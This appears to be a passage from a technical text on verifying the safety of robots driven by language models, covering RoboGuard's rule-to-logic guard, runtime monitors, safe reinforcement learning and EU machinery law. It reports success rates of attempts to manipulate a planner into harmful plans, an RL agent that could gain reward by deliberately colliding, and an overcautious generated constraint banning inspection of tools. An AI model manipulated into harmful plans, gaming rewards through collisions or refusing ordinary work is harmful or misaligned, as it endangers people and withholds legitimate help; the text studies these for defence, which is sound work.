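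General-purpose language models can now control robots as well, and *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested whether six of them refuse unsafe instructions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, but the rule presumably allowed no exceptions. *Inspect Robots* also found that the models are quickly getting better at physical tasks, with Astra scoring 33 percentage points above GPT-5.6 Sol, so they are more likely to succeed at carrying out an unsafe instruction that they fail to refuse.

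### RoboGuard

Instead of trusting a model to follow written rules, an engineer can have a model translate them into logic and let an ordinary program check the robot's plan. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a system called RoboGuard that does this for robots whose plans come from a language model. It works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts work, the designer writes general rules in English. In the main tests these were to respect privacy, to harm nobody physically and to stay away from hazardous areas. The designer also describes the robot by listing the commands it accepts, such as *goto*, which sends it to a region, and *inspect*, which has it examine an object.
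2. While the robot moves, its mapping software keeps a world model up to date. This is a list of regions the robot can drive to and objects it has detected, with links that record which regions connect and which objects it can reach from where.
3. A second language model receives the rules, the description and the world model. It does not receive the user's orders, so nobody can talk it out of a rule. For each rule it reasons step by step and writes constraints in temporal logic.
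4. A program joins all the constraints with "and" and turns the result into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each command in the plan. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan satisfies the constraints and the robot may carry it out.
5. If it does not, the program rejects the plan and returns the constraints instead.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last step as following the user's wishes as far as safety permits, but their algorithm returns either the whole plan or only the constraints. If a plan has nine harmless steps and one forbidden step, the whole plan fails and the planner has to try again.

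In one of their examples, the rule is "Do not harm anyone", and the world model places a person in a region called ground_21. The second model turned the rule into

$$\Box\,\neg\,\mathit{goto}(\mathit{ground\_21}),$$

which means that the robot never issues a command to go to that region. Its stated reason was that the robot might collide with the person there. The proposed plan began by going to ground_21, so the program rejected it.

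The English rule mentions no robot, but the constraint can only refer to commands that this robot accepts, applied to regions and objects in its current world model. Suppose the delivery robot gets an arm and a new command, *push*. If somebody is standing behind a trolley, the same rule should now also produce

$$\Box\,\neg\,\mathit{push}(\mathit{trolley\_1}).$$

The designer has to add *push* to the robot's description but does not have to change "Do not harm anyone." That is a world-level rule, separate from the controller specification, which a language model writes anew whenever the scene changes.

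The rules may still change with the job. In further tests, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule for a robot that searches for disaster victims, and dropped the rule about hazardous areas for one that inspects construction sites.

In tests, RoboGuard blocked nearly all harmful plans, including those produced by deliberate attempts to manipulate the planner, and allowed every harmless task.

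### What the plan check leaves unproved

Ravichandran and colleagues formally guarantee that, whatever plan the first model proposes, the output satisfies the generated constraints. They say this ensures safety only if the constraints match what the designer meant. In the notation used earlier, the constraints serve as the specification $S$, and the program checks that the plan satisfies $S$. Nobody proves $A \land S \Rightarrow R$, the step from the constraints to "Do not harm anyone", so the system relies on a language model's reasoning for that step.

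The published constraints show how the step can fail. For a doorway, the second model wrote

$$\Box\bigl(\mathit{goto}(\mathit{doorway\_1}) \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\neg\,\mathit{goto}(\mathit{doorway\_1})\bigr)$$

and gave as its reason that the robot should not block the exit and must leave "immediately". But $\Diamond$ means "eventually", so the formula would accept a robot that leaves after an hour. The language model did not invent this formula. The designers' own prompt recommends it as a pattern for rules about blocking.

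The formula has a further problem, because it concerns commands instead of positions. One of the robot's other commands is *answer*, which makes it reply to the user without moving. A plan that goes to the doorway and then answers a question appears to satisfy the formula, since the second command is not *goto(doorway_1)*, yet the robot is still standing in the exit. A better constraint would require the next command to send the robot somewhere else:

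$$\Box\Bigl(\mathit{goto}(\mathit{doorway\_1}) \Rightarrow \bigcirc \bigvee_{r \neq \mathit{doorway\_1}} \mathit{goto}(r)\Bigr).$$

The large symbol means "or", taken over every other region $r$. Even this formula doesn't limit how many seconds the robot stays, because plain temporal logic doesn't measure time in seconds.

The constraint about ground_21 has a similar gap. The *goto* command specifies only a destination, and the robot chooses the route. Suppose a corridor has three regions in a row and a person is in the middle one. The constraint forbids going to the middle region but allows going from one end to the other, even though the only route leads past the person. Whether the robot hits her then depends on whether its ordinary navigation software keeps the distances calculated from braking and delay.

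Constraints can also be too strict. The second model turned the rule against harming anyone into a constraint that the robot must never inspect a drill or a hammer, on the grounds that both are potentially harmful. This robot would not help a maintenance worker find a lost drill.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on maps of an office floor with and without step-by-step reasoning in the second model. Attempts to get a harmful plan through succeeded 4.3% of the time with reasoning, 12.8% without it, and 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random. Since the checking program enforces whatever constraints it receives, they attribute the increase to worse constraints. In the example they print, the model without reasoning overlooked a person and banned the robot from a doorway it only needed to avoid blocking.

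By the same reasoning, the remaining 4.3% probably also comes mostly from faulty constraints. But this test counts a faulty constraint only if that constraint lets a harmful plan through. The doorway formula could be wrong in every run without affecting the figure, as long as it let no harmful plan through.

The constraints also depend on the world model being accurate. In one test on a real robot, the world model contained no people at first, so no constraint covered people and the robot was free to explore. After its detector found a person, the second model wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them. If the detector had missed the person, the program would have approved a plan to drive to where they stood, and the guarantee would still have been correct as stated.

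Ravichandran and colleagues accept that RoboGuard needs an accurate, current world model, and they leave protecting perception to separate safeguards. They also accept that temporal logic may be the wrong language where continuous motion is critical to safety, but say the design would work with another. For example, a rule in signal temporal logic could limit the robot's speed near a person. Neither answer addresses mistranslation, because a model can misstate a rule in any notation.

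An engineer can remove the translation step for some rules. The earlier rule for the lift doorway, $\Box(\mathit{person} \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathit{robot})$, refers to where people and robots are, so it applies to every scene without rewriting. The engineer can write it once, check it carefully and have the software supply only the facts about who is in the doorway. A detector can still get those facts wrong, but no model can change "immediately" to "eventually" in translation. Nobody has a formula like this for "respect privacy", and for that rule a translation that is usually right is probably better than no check.

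## Checking assumptions in operation and after a change of robot

Brakes wear out, floors get wet and owners replace parts, so a robot may stop matching the assumptions of its proof. A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether a proof's assumptions still hold. Engineers can write one by hand, but they can easily check the wrong thing, so Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the verified model.

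### Deriving a monitor from a model

Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. It can hold $m$ litres and now holds $x$. At least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, the controller chooses a flow $f$ in litres per second, which is negative when the tank drains. The model allows any flow from $-1$ to $(m-x)/\varepsilon$, so the tank cannot overfill before the next decision.

A monitor that checked only the water level would react too late, because the tank has already overflowed once the level exceeds $m$. Mitsch and Platzer instead take two successive sets of readings and check whether some run of the model leads from the first to the second:

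$$\langle \alpha \rangle\,(x = x^+ \land f = f^+ \land t = t^+).$$

Here $\alpha$ is one cycle of the model, $t$ is the time since the last decision, and the plus sign marks the later readings. The angle brackets mean "at least one run of $\alpha$ ends with".

A computer cannot evaluate this formula quickly enough during operation, because $\alpha$ contains a free choice of flow and a differential equation. The theorem prover does that work in advance. It replaces the choice with the limits on the flow and the differential equation with its solution, which leaves simple arithmetic:

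$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon} \;\land\; x^+ = x + f^+t^+ \;\land\; x \ge 0 \;\land\; x^+ \ge 0 \;\land\; 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a 100-litre tank holds 99 litres, and the controller chooses an inflow of 0.4 litres per second. One second later the tank should hold 99.4 litres. If the sensor reads 99.6, the equation has failed, perhaps because a valve is stuck, even though the tank has not overflowed. Real readings never match an equation exactly, so the engineer has to allow a margin of error around the predicted level.

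The prover also shows that the original formula is true whenever the arithmetic condition holds. The monitor may raise false alarms, but it never approves a pair of readings that the model rules out.

Mitsch and Platzer derive three kinds of monitor:

- A *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the actuators and substitutes the fallback action if the model forbids the command.
- A *model monitor* compares successive readings with the whole model, including its physics.
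- A *prediction monitor* checks whether a command would still be safe if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount before the next cycle.

The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, which may be too late, so the prediction monitor has to allow for deviations in advance. This works only if the engineer can say how large the deviation might be. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to the executable program and tried it on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the model describes the physical surroundings accurately, which the monitors check during operation.

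### A check on worn brakes

The old delivery robot is driving at 1 metre per second when its controller commands full braking. The proof assumed that the brakes slow it by $b = 1$ metre per second every second, but they have worn and now manage only 0.7. After a cycle of 0.2 seconds, the speed should satisfy

$$v^+ \le v - b\,t^+ = 1 - 1 \times 0.2 = 0.80.$$

The robot is actually moving at 0.86 metres per second, so the check fails and the model monitor raises an alarm.

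After 0.2 seconds of braking, the robot has travelled only 6 millimetres further than it should have, so the check needs an accurate speed sensor. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.02 m/s, the monitor has to accept any measured drop of at least 0.16 m/s. The real drop of 0.14 m/s could register as 0.18 m/s and pass. Over half a second of braking, the real drop is 0.35 m/s and registers as at most 0.39 m/s. The monitor requires at least 0.46 m/s over that time, so it always detects the fault.

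A controller monitor would not detect the worn brakes. Mitsch and colleagues generated one for their ground robot, and its braking condition requires the controller to command a deceleration of $b$. The controller did command that deceleration, so the condition would be met.

The alarm triggers the fallback action, which for this robot is braking, but the brakes are already fully on. Suppose a person was 2 metres away when braking began and keeps walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. With good brakes, the robot would stop just as she reached it, but with the worn ones it is still moving at 0.36 metres per second when they collide.

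The engineer therefore has to find the wear before an emergency, for example by running the check at every ordinary stop. It also helps to assume weaker brakes in the proof than the robot has, as for the cart. If the delivery robot's proof assumes braking of only 0.7, the passive-safety condition requires 4.12 metres instead of 3.04. A monitor that raises the alarm when braking falls to 0.85 then gives mechanics time to replace the brakes while the proof still applies.

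### When the faulty sensor supplies the evidence

In Mitsch and Platzer's design, the monitor reads the same sensors as the controller. Suppose the camera freezes on an image of a person 5 metres ahead while the robot drives on at 1 metre per second. The reported distance stays at 5 metres, as it would with a working camera if the person were walking away at 1 metre per second. The model allows people to walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, so the monitor accepts the readings. If the person is standing still, the robot hits them five seconds after the camera freezes, and the monitor raises no alarm.

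A dead camera that always shows an empty corridor is just as hard to detect, since the corridor may well stay empty. A monitor can detect a sensor fault only if the fault produces readings inconsistent with the model.

Checking the time stamp on each image would reveal the freeze. For other faults, the engineer needs a second source of evidence that fails for different reasons, such as a laser scanner alongside the camera. A second camera running the same detector would probably miss the same wheelchair user.

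### Checking actions during training

A robot that learns by trial and error can do harm before it has learned anything, so Fulton, Hunt and colleagues applied these monitors during training. Their system in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learns from images. When the agent proposes an action, an object detector finds the positions of objects in the image and a controller monitor checks the action against the verified model. If the check fails, the system picks a safe action at random.

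The detector only has to find objects that matter for safety. In one test world, the agent earns points by collecting X shapes and must avoid O shapes. The detector locates the agent and the O shapes, while the agent learns about the X shapes from the image and its rewards. The corridor rule "never strike a person" requires a detector for people but not for parcels or door numbers. The designer could use the world-level rule to decide which objects need a detector.

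Fulton, Hunt and colleagues made the training images by pasting one picture of each relevant object onto a background in different positions and at different angles. That was enough for simple two-dimensional worlds, but people in a corridor vary far more than the objects in those worlds.

In all four worlds, the agents trained with the monitor never broke a safety rule. Agents trained with the same learning algorithm but no monitor broke the rules between 3,733 and 13,983 times per world. The monitor reduced the reward little or not at all, and in a car-following task it raised the reward from 529 to 967. In one world, the agent could earn more points by hitting an obstacle, because the collision scattered more items for it to collect, but the monitor still blocked these collisions.

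The guarantee assumes that the detector places every safety-relevant object within a fixed distance of its true position, and that the designer knows the maximum number of such objects. A detector that misses a person breaks this assumption. The proof also assumes that training starts in a safe state, that a safe action is always available, and that the models of the agent and its surroundings are correct.

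An earlier learning algorithm by Fulton and Platzer lifts all restrictions on the agent if the model turns out to be wrong, since no action then has a valid proof. It then rewards the agent for returning to situations that the model predicts well. Their experiments suggest that this works quickly, but braking seems wiser in a corridor with people.

### Moving a rule to another robot

Replacing a part raises the same question as wear, except that the engineer can answer it before the robot goes back to work:

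1. Keep the world-level rule word for word.
2. List every assumption in the proof that names a sensor, a delay or a limit, together with the values for which the proof holds.
3. Measure these quantities on the new robot in the worst conditions it will meet. Include the ones that nobody meant to change, because a heavier battery can weaken the braking.
4. Check whether each new value lies inside the proved bounds. Most bounds are one-sided. A delay may be shorter than $\varepsilon$, for instance, but not longer.
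5. If a value lies outside, check whether the proof treats that quantity as a symbol. If it does, put the new value into the formulas and recalculate the distances, speed caps and monitor thresholds. If it does not, repeat the proof.
6. If the robot can now move in a way that the model leaves out, extend the model and prove the rule again.
7. Test the monitors on the new robot, for example by deliberately weakening its brakes on an empty track.

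The table applies this to three changes to the old delivery robot, which needs 3.04 metres at 1 metre per second when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 seconds.

| Change | New value | Distance needed (m) | If the proof uses symbols | If the proof fixed $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensor | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 2.51 | Still applies | Still applies |
| Slower computer | $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 3.59 | Applies with the new value | New proof |
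| Wheels that also roll sideways | New kind of motion | Unknown | New proof | New proof |

The engineer does not need to change anything for the better sensor. The proof allows any delay up to 0.2 seconds, so the robot can continue to keep a distance of 3.04 metres. The engineer needs to update $\varepsilon$ only if the robot is to use the shorter distance.

With the slower computer, the old distance is unsafe. The theorem of Mitsch and colleagues holds for every value of $\varepsilon$, so the engineer only has to recalculate the distance. If the distance must stay at 3.04 metres, the robot has to slow to 0.82 metres per second. A model monitor would warn someone who swaps the computer and forgets the calculation, because it checks that no cycle takes longer than the assumed $\varepsilon$.

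Changing a number is not enough for the sideways wheels, because the model assumes that the robot always moves in the direction it faces. Mitsch and colleagues leave sideways motion to future work. The old distance formula may also hold for the new wheels, but somebody has to prove it. Until then, the old model monitor would reject every sideways movement. The robot may also need sensors on its sides.

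A new skill does not always require a new proof. For example, following a person to the lift uses only the curves and accelerations that the model already allows, and the theorem covers any controller that chooses among them.

A learned controller that works from images is harder to transfer. A sharper camera produces different images, so tests of the old camera's perception contract no longer count as evidence. Corsi and colleagues had to certify FEARL's controller again when they moved it to a real robot, even though the rule had not changed.

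### Checking recorded behaviour from outside

A regulator usually has no model of the robot from which to derive a monitor. In Sanano and colleagues' SAFE-SMART, regulators write rules in signal temporal logic, check recorded runs against them and report how often and how badly the robot broke each rule. Designers then retrain the controller and submit it again.

Besides the racing game, Sanano and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, in simulation. They checked 100 runs before retraining and 100 after.

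| Rule | Runs that kept it, before | Runs that kept it, after | Worst robustness value, before | Worst robustness value, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, steer gently again within 50 time steps | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal within 800 time steps | 18% | 54% | −1.65 | −0.88 |
| After coming within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, move away within 50 time steps | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.23 |

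Compliance with all three rules improved, but for two of them the worst run was as bad as before. The retrained robot also reached its goal in a small real enclosure, where the original often failed, though it turned more often than in simulation.

This method can show that a robot breaks a rule, and whether a change helped under the test conditions. A regulator can apply the same rules to a replacement robot on the day it arrives, without a list of its delays and braking limits. Recordings from a ceiling camera can show a collision that the robot's own camera missed because it had frozen.

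Recordings cannot show that a robot will always follow the rule. After 100 independent runs without a violation, a regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of similar runs would contain one. At a rate just under 3%, a robot that makes 50 trips a day could still break the rule more than once a day on average. If nobody steps out of a doorway during the runs, a rule about doorways holds in all of them without being tested. Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to rare events and to recordings with large measurement errors.

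### Modified machines under EU law

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machine needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. The industrial supplier item24 summarises this as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates new safety risks or increases existing ones. The legal definition also requires that the change call for additional guards or other protective measures. Anyone who makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the modified machine, or for the part that the change affects.

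The better sensor would probably not count, because it adds no risk. The sideways wheels probably would count if the owner fitted them without the manufacturer's involvement and the robot then needed side sensors to protect people. The slower computer is less clear, because a longer safe distance may remove the added risk. The legal test also depends on what the manufacturer foresaw, which has no counterpart in the mathematics. A manufacturer could reduce this doubt by publishing the range of delays and braking rates that its proof covers. Ordinary brake wear is presumably not a modification, so maintenance and monitors have to deal with it.

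The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, as Murphy (2026) confirmed in May 2026 in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Manufacturers must follow the old Machinery Directive until then, and the German accident insurers' association (DGUV) explains in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that there is no period in which they can choose between the two.

Learned controllers may face further requirements. In 2026 the EU removed machinery, including safety components that use AI, from the directly applicable high-risk rules of its AI Act. According to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.
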